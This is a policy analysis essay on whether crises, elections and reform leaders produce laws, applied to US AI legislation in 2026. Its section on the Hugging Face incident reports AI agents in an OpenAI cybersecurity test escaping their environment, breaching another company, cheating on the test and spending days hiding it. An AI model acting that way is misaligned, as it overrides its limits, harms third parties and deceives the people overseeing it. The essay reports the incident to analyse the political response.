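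More time and expertise would not necessarily have helped. Central bankers and bank regulators spent six years negotiating the Basel II rules on bank capital, largely away from public pressure. Romano argues that the rules still made the crisis worse by encouraging banks around the world to hold the same mortgage-related assets. This weakens the case for citing Romano as a reason to delay an AI law, because waiting is not much of a remedy if patient experts also make serious mistakes.

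Romano instead recommends a sunset clause, under which a crisis law would expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed it. Independent experts would first review the law against criteria written into it, and their recommendation would automatically go to a floor vote if the committees did nothing. Regulators could also grant waivers and try different rules on a small scale, which would give the reviewers better evidence.

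This theory predicts that Congress would respond to an AI disaster by borrowing rules from another industry, assigning an agency more work than it could do, and then leaving the mistakes in place. The reaction to Mythos had some of these features. Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, proposed copying the system for approving medicines. That system might suit AI, but Romano would expect such a quick move to a familiar model.

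### How financial reforms wear down

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that financial reform usually follows a crisis but supports legislating at that point. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) argues that the public and small investors are too scattered to defend their interests in normal times, so well-organised companies usually win. In a crisis, politicians can briefly gain by representing the public, and a serious law becomes possible. When attention fades, agencies write weaker rules than legislators intended, enforcement slackens, and legislators repeal parts of the law. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

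Dodd-Frank followed the pattern quickly. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, reports that regulators drafted elaborate rules on bankers' incentive pay and never adopted them. Congress raised the asset threshold for the closest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee concedes that rushed laws can overregulate and that $50 billion was probably too low, but thinks $250 billion may be too high. Europe was slower both to tighten regulation and to loosen it, perhaps because no single party can win control of the EU and reverse its policy.

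For AI, Coffee's theory predicts a fairly strong law after a disaster, followed by higher thresholds, late rules and weak enforcement. The FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds are adjustable, which would make them easy to raise. The imbalance between the two sides is also familiar, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, according to gabsherm.

Romano disputes that the public is defenceless, noting that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on financial rules all the time and that businesses often disagree with each other. Romano also accuses Coffee of inconsistency for expecting agencies both to remove a law's mistakes and to give in to industry. But both can happen together, because companies press agencies to relax whatever rules are expensive, which will include some bad ones and some good ones.

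### Evidence on crises and regulation

Both theories depend on crises mattering as much as Romano and Coffee think. Romano (2024) tested this in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, using 25 important banking laws, 10 of them from around three crises. Romano counted how often federal banking rules used words that usually create obligations. The count rose by about 17 per cent on average in the year after a crisis law, compared with 3 per cent after other laws. The comparison covers only six crisis laws and eleven others, the only ones far enough apart in time to include.

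In *Discussion of Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial*, the economist Trebbi (2024) says the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since it covers only three banking crises. Word counts also often fail to distinguish deregulation from regulation, because an exemption can add words. This may explain how Romano's count could keep rising after Dodd-Frank while Coffee saw the law weakening. More importantly, a longer rulebook isn't necessarily a worse one, since lawmakers may have learned from the crisis that the problem needed a complicated answer.

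*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge, 2022) found a strong link between crises and major securities laws but a much weaker one for banking laws, and advised banking reformers not to wait for a crisis. That advice may apply to AI too, since California enacted SB 53 in 2025 without an AI disaster.

### Whether a sunset clause would help an AI law

AI changes faster than finance, which strengthens Romano's case for reviewing a law after a few years. The draft Great American AI Act has a three-year limit, which is shorter than the one Romano suggests.

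According to Romano, Coffee fears that companies would capture the review. Romano answers that public hearings are harder to capture than the quiet work of an agency, and that past reviews did not destroy regulation. In the late 1970s, 35 states passed sunset laws for their agencies. Some agencies closed, but no major one did. However, research on these reviews is limited, and few of those agencies probably faced opponents as rich as the leading AI companies.

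A sunset should worry supporters of AI rules mainly because it makes a law easier for opponents to end. Developers who want to end a law without a sunset have to get a repeal through both chambers and past the president, but if the law has a sunset, they only have to block its renewal, which 41 senators or a veto could be enough to do. Romano's automatic floor vote would get the renewal past an unfriendly committee chair, but not necessarily past a filibuster.

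Lawmakers could get many of the benefits with less risk by letting only the technical standards expire and keeping the agency and reporting duties permanent. They could also have a stricter rule take effect if Congress failed to act. Developers would then have a reason to want a review, much as they would want a quick end to the Sanders–Casar pause. But Congress would have to agree to the stricter rule in advance.

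### Narrow statutes and executive power

In November 2026 the Cato Institute also argued for restraint, but mainly because it distrusts the executive. It thinks the Trump administration has used its influence over AI releases arbitrarily, particularly against Anthropic, and that a broad safety law would give Trump and later presidents a way to punish companies whose models produce speech they dislike.

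Cato therefore wants any safety law to name one responsible agency and define catastrophic risk as objectively as possible. It praises the definition in Anthropic's draft bill, which uses much the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. The government would have to prove its case to a judge before shutting down a model, with a faster procedure for emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce order a shutdown. Cato also suggests clarifying when companies are liable for harm from AI agents they use internally, a gap it links to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

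Court review would make arbitrary shutdowns less likely, though Cato acknowledges that such protections would slow the response to a real emergency. The numerical threshold would help less. It defines the harm precisely, but an official trying to prevent that harm must estimate how likely a particular model is to cause it, and experts who agree on the definition could still disagree completely about the estimate.

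Cato predicts that only a light and narrow bill can become law, because Trump could veto anything heavier. But Cato's concern about executive power is also a reason to pass a law soon. The administration banned Mythos in June 2026 without a frontier AI statute, under what Leicht and Phillips-Robins call "contested legal authority". If Congress leaves the law as it is, a president could do the same thing again.

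## What crises do to legislation

Research on disasters, mass shootings and financial crashes suggests that legislators often introduce more bills after a crisis but don't reliably pass more laws. When they do pass one, its direction depends heavily on who is in power and which proposals they already had. Romano and Coffee disagree about whether crisis laws are any good, but both make the stronger assumption that crises produce them.

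### Why some disasters matter more than others

The political scientist Thomas Birkland was among the first researchers to examine focusing events systematically. In *After Disaster*, he compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

Crises have had very different effects on legislation. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska, and public anger at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results, according to Birkland. The meltdown's effects were hard to see, and politicians already disagreed bitterly about nuclear power.

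*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events, such as disasters, change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups then often try to widen the debate or contain it, so the attention doesn't automatically help reformers.

Disasters can also draw attention away from prevention. According to Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, witnesses at congressional hearings about a specific earthquake mostly discussed disaster relief, while those at other earthquake hearings mostly discussed the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. An AI incident might similarly lead legislators to concentrate on shutting down a dangerous model and neglect ways of catching the danger earlier.

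These comparisons don't show how many laws Congress would have passed without the disasters. To estimate that, researchers need many similar shocks and a group of legislatures that did not experience them.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

American mass shootings come closer to meeting those conditions. They are sudden, their timing is close to random, and the states where none occurred provide a comparison. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses these features to estimate how shootings affect legislation. It covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states, and 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. It counts only shootings that killed at least four people, and leaves out gang crime and most family killings.

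A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 per cent the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The number of gun laws enacted rose by about 9 per cent, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

To determine whether new laws loosened or tightened gun restrictions, Luca and colleagues hired eight people to read summaries of them without knowing the state, year or party in control. In states with Republican legislatures, a shooting roughly doubled the number of laws that loosened restrictions. Shootings had no significant effect on laws passed by Democratic legislatures, or on laws that tightened restrictions. For example, after a gunman attacked a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state's legislators voted to let teachers carry guns in schools. One Republican supporter argued that armed staff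 could stop an attacker.

Luca and colleagues suggest that parties use the extra attention to legislate on issues where their own voters trust them. Gun owners were also much better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that this was changing and advocates of stricter laws would in future have specific policies ready whenever guns were in the news.

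Republican legislators loosened gun laws after mass shootings, and local voters do not seem to explain why. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. Perhaps the legislators acted because their most active supporters across the state wanted looser laws.

The findings on whether laws became tighter or looser are less certain than the finding on bills. The two readers assigned to each law agreed on its direction only 52 per cent of the time, so Luca and colleagues could use just 37 per cent of the laws. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to tighter laws under both parties, but that result rests on only 11 cases. The method also misses the effect of any shooting that changed policy across the whole country at once.

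Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a disaster will produce the law one favours. After an AI incident, a majority that dislikes regulation could pass what it already wanted, such as more money for cyber defence, without imposing any duties on developers.

### The 1938 drug law

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is a classic example of stricter regulation prompted by a disaster. Its history is well documented because David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the original bill, published an account, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, within months of the Act's passage. He admits in it to being a biased judge.

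Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill in June 1933. Food, drug and cosmetics companies opposed it, and so did many newspapers that depended on their advertising. The companies thought Congress would eventually pass something, so, according to Cavers, they tried to make the law narrow while convincing the public that it was adequate. They had considerable success. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 for amendments that limited the government's power to seize mislabelled products. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate even health-related advertising, and the bill died.

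In the autumn of 1937, while a new version of the federal food and drug bill was pending, a company in Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug. The company's chemist had checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The solvent was poisonous, and at least 73 people died.

Cavers considered the deaths directly responsible for an important new provision requiring manufacturers to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1933 the drafters had stayed within the FDA's existing role, which was mostly to catch violations after they happened. Cavers thought a more ambitious licensing system would have been politically impossible then. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

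The disaster did not save the rest of the original plan. In March 1938, while the deaths were still recent, Congress gave control of food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had weaker penalties and had lobbied hard for it. Cavers also wrote that there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. On this account, the deaths changed the law's provisions on untested drugs more than its chances of passing.

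*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a common "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event outrages the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. But the public seems to have played only a small part in passing the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Cavers found that the bill reached the front page of the New York Times only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Months after it passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

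Carpenter has argued that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main cause of the change. According to the magazine Asterisk, they already wanted the power to approve drugs when the poisonings happened, and they shaped how people understood the deaths, which received limited news coverage. This is compatible with Cavers's account if officials already had the remedy in mind and the deaths gave them the argument for it. But it also means that a similar disaster in a field without such an agency might have led to much less change.

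### Financial crises and weaker governments

A crisis can make reform harder by weakening the government that would have to pass it. *Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) compares politics in about 70 countries in the five years before a financial crisis and the five years after it.

After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points and the opposition's rose by 8. Across the sample, those shares averaged 56 and 37 per cent. Governments that came to power after the crash were weaker too, so voters were not simply punishing whoever had been in office when it happened. Legislatures also split among more parties, and the share of survey respondents with moderate views fell after three of the four types of crisis.

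Mian and colleagues then looked at whether these governments reformed finance, using an index of seven policies such as interest-rate controls and bank supervision. Higher scores on its 21-point scale mean freer markets, and the economists who built it did not count a change of less than one point as a reform. The average change after a crisis ranged from −0.13 points for banking crises to 0.78 for currency crises.

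Large reforms in opposite directions could average out to near zero. When Mian and colleagues counted big changes in either direction, their estimates were too imprecise to show whether reform had stalled. They describe the evidence for gridlock as much less clear-cut than the evidence for polarisation.

The study also leaves out the crisis years, so it provides little evidence about laws passed during a crisis. It dates the American banking crisis from 2007 to at least 2010, the year of the Dodd-Frank Act. Coffee's advice to legislate during a crisis could therefore still be right.

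Whether the comparison applies to AI depends on the type of crisis. A financial crash sets creditors against debtors, which may be why politics becomes so divided. A cyberattack by an AI system does not split the public in the same way. Mass layoffs might, since some people would gain from the same automation that put others out of work.

### What makes a crisis lead to lasting rules

Chatham House compared three crises that had very different results. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to a broad set of new rules. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments created an international Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules. Regulators also began scoring banks on their importance to the financial system, and banks that score above a threshold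 automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Poorer countries had little say in many of the reforms that affected them.

WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks as a result, but little changed internationally because no international body had the authority or a prepared procedure to respond.

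COVID-19 officially killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of excess deaths are far higher, but it produced few lasting international rules or institutions. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. The later Pandemic Agreement has gaps or non-binding language on important subjects, including fair access to vaccines.

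COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three, so the amount of harm is clearly a poor guide to how much reform will follow. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting international rules when:

- The problem is clear and undeniable.
- It harms all the major powers about equally, so none can blame the others or gain an advantage.
- It happens in a field where people already trust technical experts.
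- Institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, especially since COVID-19 met almost none of them. They are also conditions for international rules, and a national government can act when fewer of them are met. Britain, for example, did not need agreement from other major powers to reorganise its cyber defences.

### The Hugging Face incident

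On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a startup where developers store and share AI models. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that about 700 took part in the breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents had been cheating on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

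Members of Congress proposed laws within two days. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model does something risky that its developer did not intend. At the same time, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits in the FRONTIER Act, as Henrys reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*.

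A second burst of activity came in September, after a new warning from inside the industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic, saying that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked both senators' actions to the breach and the resignation. Sanders announced the bill to ban superintelligence in the same week.

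Also in September, the heads of six technology companies signed their voluntary accord with Trump on audits and other safety measures. According to WPXI, Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law. It asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

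Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" the next day. Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, and the law professor Paul Ohm suggested strict liability for agents that injure people or damage critical infrastructure. This would make a company responsible even if nobody could prove it had been careless. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. A cybersecurity executive asked for better information-sharing between the government and utility operators.

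Very little in this response was new.

| Response | What existed before 21 July 2026 | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner's call for the National Security Agency to test models before release | The proposal itself | Not adopted |
| Independent audits in the FRONTIER Act | Audit duties in the Great American AI Act, a draft from June | Introduced, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047, from 2024 | Proposed, not passed |
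| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Sanders's March bill to halt data centre construction until Congress enacted safeguards | Introduced, not passed |
| Accord between company leaders and Trump | Voluntary model reviews under Trump's June executive order | Signed, but voluntary |

Warner told reporters that the incident showed why the government should test models first. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had almost certainly written most of it before OpenAI's disclosure, as Kingdon's theory predicts. The incident's effect is easy to overestimate because some of these bills would probably have appeared in 2026 anyway.

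So far the pattern resembles the one for gun laws, with many new bills and no new federal statute. That could change, since Luca and colleagues measured laws in the year after a shooting, and by early December only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. WPXI reported that lawmakers had not yet decided which ideas belonged in a final law, whether it should override state rules, or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI.

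The party in power also seems to have influenced the direction of the response. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and the one measure that took effect matched Trump's preference for voluntary action. But AI divides the parties less neatly than guns do. Moran and Hawley are Republicans, and at the September hearing Democrat Gary Peters and Republican Joni Ernst both worried that strict American rules would help China. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue AI agents run loose. Party control of Congress may therefore be a weaker predictor of the next AI law than it would be of a gun law.

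The accord does not yet appear to have reduced the pressure for legislation. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press in December that federal rules looked more likely than a year earlier, citing growing public interest and pressure from new state laws.

Judged by Chatham House's conditions, the incident was a promising trigger for national rules but a poor one for international rules. Nobody disputed the cause, since OpenAI had disclosed it, and cybersecurity has respected experts. But the main victim was a single startup, so other major powers had little reason to feel they had suffered equally.

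### The dispute over warning shots

At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." In AI safety, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm but reveals the danger of a much worse disaster. Many people in the field expect such events to lead to regulation. They argue that extinction or loss of control sounds like science fiction to most politicians, and that a real incident would make these risks believable.

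Supporters often cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986. Within five months, governments had agreed on two treaties, one requiring them to report nuclear accidents and one arranging for them to help each other. Chatham House attributes this partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed and gave Cold War rivals somewhere to negotiate. AI has no equivalent agency. Chernobyl was also a major disaster, so it is weak evidence of how governments respond to near misses.

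Some campaigners for AI regulation call the idea that a disaster would bring about regulation a myth. They point out that people recognise a warning only if they already understand the danger. As Leicht also warned, the cause may emerge too late. If an AI system that controlled hospital equipment killed thousands of intensive-care patients, hospitals might first blame power cuts or faulty software, and their lawyers would have reasons to prefer an innocent explanation. The campaigners also think that hoping for a disaster is callous and distracts people from the slow work of persuasion.

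Other critics argue that the concept of a warning shot is circular. By definition, the worst did not happen, so anyone who doubts the danger can treat the event as a minor bug that engineers have since fixed. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot may never accept that they have seen one. Repeated near misses can even make them more relaxed, as happened before many industrial accidents.

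The Hugging Face incident is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. Politicians of both parties treated it as a warning within days, and OpenAI called the breach a warning about increasingly capable AI, according to ABC News. But it was an unusually easy case because the company responsible knew what had happened and published a report. In the hospital example, nobody would know at first what had happened, and some of those involved would have reasons not to investigate.

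One reply to the campaigners is that advocates can prepare for moments of public attention without hoping for disasters. They should keep some staff and money in reserve if attention comes in bursts, and spend more on persuasion now if it grows steadily. Most of the work is the same either way, because even a dramatic incident does little to help advocates who haven't prepared.

Others reply that a smaller accident can help even if no law follows. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, operators around the world modeled an international association on that institute. The September accord might become useful in the same way if its audits are rigorous. Engineers can also learn from accidents, as air-crash investigators do.

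A more optimistic group thinks no warning shot is necessary. Concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and job losses could create political pressure without an accident. Politicians who understood that AI might kill them too would have a personal reason to act early, which most industrial risks do not give them. Sceptics answer that abstract arguments rarely change people's minds, though some think a vivid fictional scenario might work as well as a real disaster.

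Crises can also provoke overreaction. People seem to object more to deaths caused by driverless cars than to deaths caused by human drivers, which could delay a technology that saves lives. Anyone who thinks the danger from advanced AI is small could reasonably fear that a frightening but minor incident would lead to rules that do more harm than good.

The record of 2026 supports a middle position. Incidents can quickly attract political attention without mass deaths, but that attention has not yet produced a binding federal rule. A fairer test would set the standard in advance, such as whether Congress passes a law by the end of 2027 that requires model testing or incident reporting. Even such a law would not settle the argument, because advocates had been drafting bills and warning politicians for years before the breach. Those who believe in warning shots and those who believe in groundwork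 could both cite the law as evidence.

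## What elections and reform leaders do to legislation

Advocates can prepare for an election more easily than for a disaster because they know the date in advance. Research on economic policy suggests that governments make large changes more often just after taking office. The effect is modest, though, and some new leaders use their first year to undo reforms. The research also applies less clearly to the American midterms of November 2026, which changed Congress but not the president.

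### Mandates and crises

In 1993 the political scientist John Keeler argued that decisive election results and severe crises open large policy windows. *Stabilitet og forandring II*, a set of Danish lecture slides by Larsen, outlines the theory. A big win makes reform seem legitimate, gives the government more power to pass it, and leads the government's own party to demand results. A crisis can help directly, or indirectly by causing the big win.

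Keeler scored the mandates of governments in Britain, France and the United States by the size of each government's victory and how far voters had swung, then compared the scores with how much legislation each government passed. This method can show whether governments with large mandates pass more laws, but not whether those laws are good.

By Keeler's measure, Democrats did very well in 2026. The latest count, in CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, gives them 260 House seats, a total they last reached in 1993, and 56 Senate seats. Two Louisiana districts will hold runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are the favourites in both. But Keeler was studying governments, and in January Democrats will be an opposition party that controls the legislature. They can claim a mandate, but they will need some Republican support to enact much of it.

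### Why rivals wait for an election

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, examined why countries put up with large deficits and high inflation for years when acting sooner would cost less overall. They used a model called the war of attrition. Two groups know that the budget needs fixing, but one of them must pay the larger share of the cost, and each can block a deal. Neither knows how much the delay is hurting the other. A group keeps waiting as long as:

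cost of waiting a little longer < chance that the other side gives in × gain from winning

If the loser pays a share α of the cost, the winner pays 1 − α, so winning saves a group 2α − 1 of the cost. When α is 0.8, for example, the winner saves 60 per cent of the cost. When α is 0.5, winning saves nothing, and both groups settle immediately.

An approaching election gives both sides a reason to refuse to concede, because the result may show which of them is stronger. After the election, the weaker side may concede. A crisis can also end the standoff by making delay more painful.

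Alesina and colleagues tested these predictions on yearly data from rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a deficit above 4.75 per cent of GDP as a crisis, which covered the worst quarter of their observations. The table shows the average fall in the deficit the following year.

| Comparison | Fall in deficit, in percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Executive election year / other years | 0.17 / 1.35 |
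| Legislative election year / other years | 0.92 / 1.36 |
| One party controls the executive and legislature / divided government | 1.40 / 0.78 |
| Presidential system / parliamentary system | 1.82 / 0.69 |

Governments did much less to reduce deficits in years when voters chose a president or other chief executive. The estimate is imprecise, and by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap for legislative elections, which are more like American midterms, is weaker still.

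In a further analysis that controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in the same year, a crisis was associated with a deficit cut of 1.5 points within a year, plus another 1.9 points in presidential systems. The cut was smaller where the executive faced tighter legal and political constraints, falling from about 3.6 points at the loosest end of a seven-point scale to 1.2 at the tightest. The United States has a president but also very tight constraints, so the first finding suggests a larger cut there and the second a smaller one.

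Some of these deficits would have shrunk without any reform, since a more normal year often follows an unusually bad one. Alesina and colleagues also acknowledge serious reverse causality problems, and they don't claim that governments that act quickly are better. A government that can act alone may put most of the cost on its opponents.

### Honeymoons

Economists use the term "honeymoon hypothesis" for the idea that new governments should reform early. Many reforms have immediate drawbacks and delayed benefits, so a leader who acts in the first year gives voters time to see the benefits before the next election.

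Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, scored 35 economies on six aspects of financial policy, including interest-rate controls and state ownership of banks, for each year from 1973 to 1996. Policy changed in 30 per cent of chief executives' first years in office, compared with 22 per cent of other years. Large reforms were also markedly more likely in first years, but most new leaders left financial policy unchanged that year.

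New leaders also moved both toward and away from reform. In Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil, new democratic leaders chose expansionist policies that delayed financial reform. Abiad and Mody therefore call the evidence for the honeymoon hypothesis mixed. Trump's return to office fits this pattern, because his administration's first major act on frontier AI was to repeal Biden's rules.

The direction of change depended on the type of crisis. A balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, raised the chance of a large reform from 3.1 to 9.7 per cent. A banking crisis lowered it from 5.5 to 2.6 per cent and made reversals about four times as likely.

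### Separating a leader from a crisis

New Zealand's experience in the 1980s shows how hard it is to credit a leader with a reform. A Labour government came to power during a currency crisis in 1984 and carried out most of the country's financial liberalisation within two years. The crisis may have forced any government to act, or it may only have created an opportunity that a more cautious one would have wasted.

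In Abiad and Mody's sample, left-wing governments liberalised finance more often than right-wing ones, the reverse of what people usually expect. This is one reason to think that the government mattered. Abiad and Mody suggest that voters trust a reform more when it conflicts with the governing party's usual ideology, because ideology is then an unlikely motive.

Goldfinch and 't Hart argue that researchers should pay more attention to leaders, since a crisis creates only the potential for major change. A cleaner test of leaders' influence would use those who took office for unrelated reasons, such as a predecessor's sudden death, but such cases are rare. In AI policy, too, a president, a scare and an election often change the politics at about the same time, so it is usually impossible to say precisely how much each contributed.

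### Leicht's forecast

In January 2026, Leicht forecast deadlock before the midterms, a short window for legislation after the new Congress met, and renewed conflict once the presidential primaries began, probably in late 2027. The forecast depended heavily on when each party would prefer to wait. It can't be scored numerically because Leicht gave no probabilities and did not define what counts as a substantial law, but most of its parts are specific enough to check.

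Leicht expected the White House to seek a federal law overriding state AI rules, probably by attaching it to a child safety bill, and expected Democrats to resist. In March the White House released a framework that would have overridden most state AI regulation, with child safety as its largest component. Democrats replied that it left out workers, privacy and transparency, among other things, according to *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (2026), a news analysis republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, who was helping to write the House Democrats' own framework, thought Democrats should wait until they had more leverage.

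By September the industry's own warnings had made Congress more anxious to act, but most members were about to leave Washington until after the election. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately", but WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reported that Democrats appeared ready to wait until they had a majority. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to.

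Leicht was therefore right about Congress, although predicting deadlock in an election year was fairly safe. But Leicht also expected little other policymaking before the midterms. Instead, without needing a vote in Congress, Trump issued an executive order on frontier models, briefly restricted two of them, and signed the September accord with company leaders.

### Waiting for better terms

Democrats had a sound tactical reason to wait. As Leicht pointed out, they could probably get any law on offer in 2026 from the next Congress too, on better terms and with more of the credit. Meanwhile, they could campaign on the issue. Republicans had reason to make a deal before the election, since their bargaining position would never be better.

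Suppose, for illustration, that Democrats valued the deal available in 2026 at 5 and expected to negotiate one worth 8 in 2027. Waiting would be worthwhile if the chance of getting the later deal was above 5/8, or about 63 per cent. A party certain to win the election might still be wrong to wait if the president was likely to veto the better bill.

The calculation also leaves out what happens during the delay. The Hugging Face breach occurred in July, while Democrats were waiting, and no federal law required OpenAI to report it. A party's leaders may reasonably expect delay to improve the law but underestimate the harm during the delay, because most of it falls on other people.

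The FRONTIER Act shows both the benefit and the risk of waiting. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Trahan was rewriting the bill after the midterms. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors and leave stricter state laws in place. Her Republican co-author, Representative Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. Democrats can pass the stronger version in the House alone, but losing its main Republican sponsor could make it harder to win the votes it needs in the Senate.

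### What voters said about AI

Leicht predicted that the midterms would not give a clear verdict on AI policy, partly because many voters would express their worries about AI through other issues. The exit polls mostly support this. The widely cited figure that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor appears to come from an NBC poll. But *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes the question as being about data centres alone. It reports that 23 per cent called the issue crucial and 33 per cent major, and that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. If the question was about data centres alone, it is less clear that this window passes the re-election test.

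Voters were much clearer about data centres. In the NBC poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities against local construction. According to Crowell & Moring, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

Three weeks before the election, two panellists quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) predicted how politicians would react to the results. Blair Levin of New York University said that if the Democrat Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race and Governor Greg Abbott lost in Texas, politicians would conclude that the revolt against AI and data centres was real. Both happened. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, said that a wave big enough to flip the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher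 AI bills, while a narrow loss would let them claim that voters had vindicated their light approach to regulation.

Some evidence already supports these predictions, but it concerns electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would also protect households from energy costs caused by data centres. That margin would be enough to override a veto. The Senate has taken no comparable vote on model safety since the election.

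Industry money had less effect than many politicians feared. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into wins. (Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.) According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, the largest of these, Leading the Future, had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries through an affiliate, Think Big. Some of the candidates Think Big supported favour AI rules. It endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and backed Yvette Clarke, who after the election told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that she wants rules on how AI companies use people's data.

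### The expected window in early 2027

Leicht's second phase cannot begin until the new Congress meets in January. The forecast depends on the claim that far fewer lawmakers will then be content to do nothing about AI, which already looks right. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, withheld his endorsement for Senate majority leader while asking both candidates for a "day one plan for responsible regulation". He told the Associated Press, in a report WFTV carried as *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, that people thought Congress hadn't done anything.

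The two candidates' answers partly reflected the dispute over sequencing. Chris Van Hollen proposed immediate, enforceable guardrails, including mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and a long-term framework later. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also wanted a joint congressional committee. Chuck Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation". Schumer won on 1 December, though senators had many other reasons for their choice.

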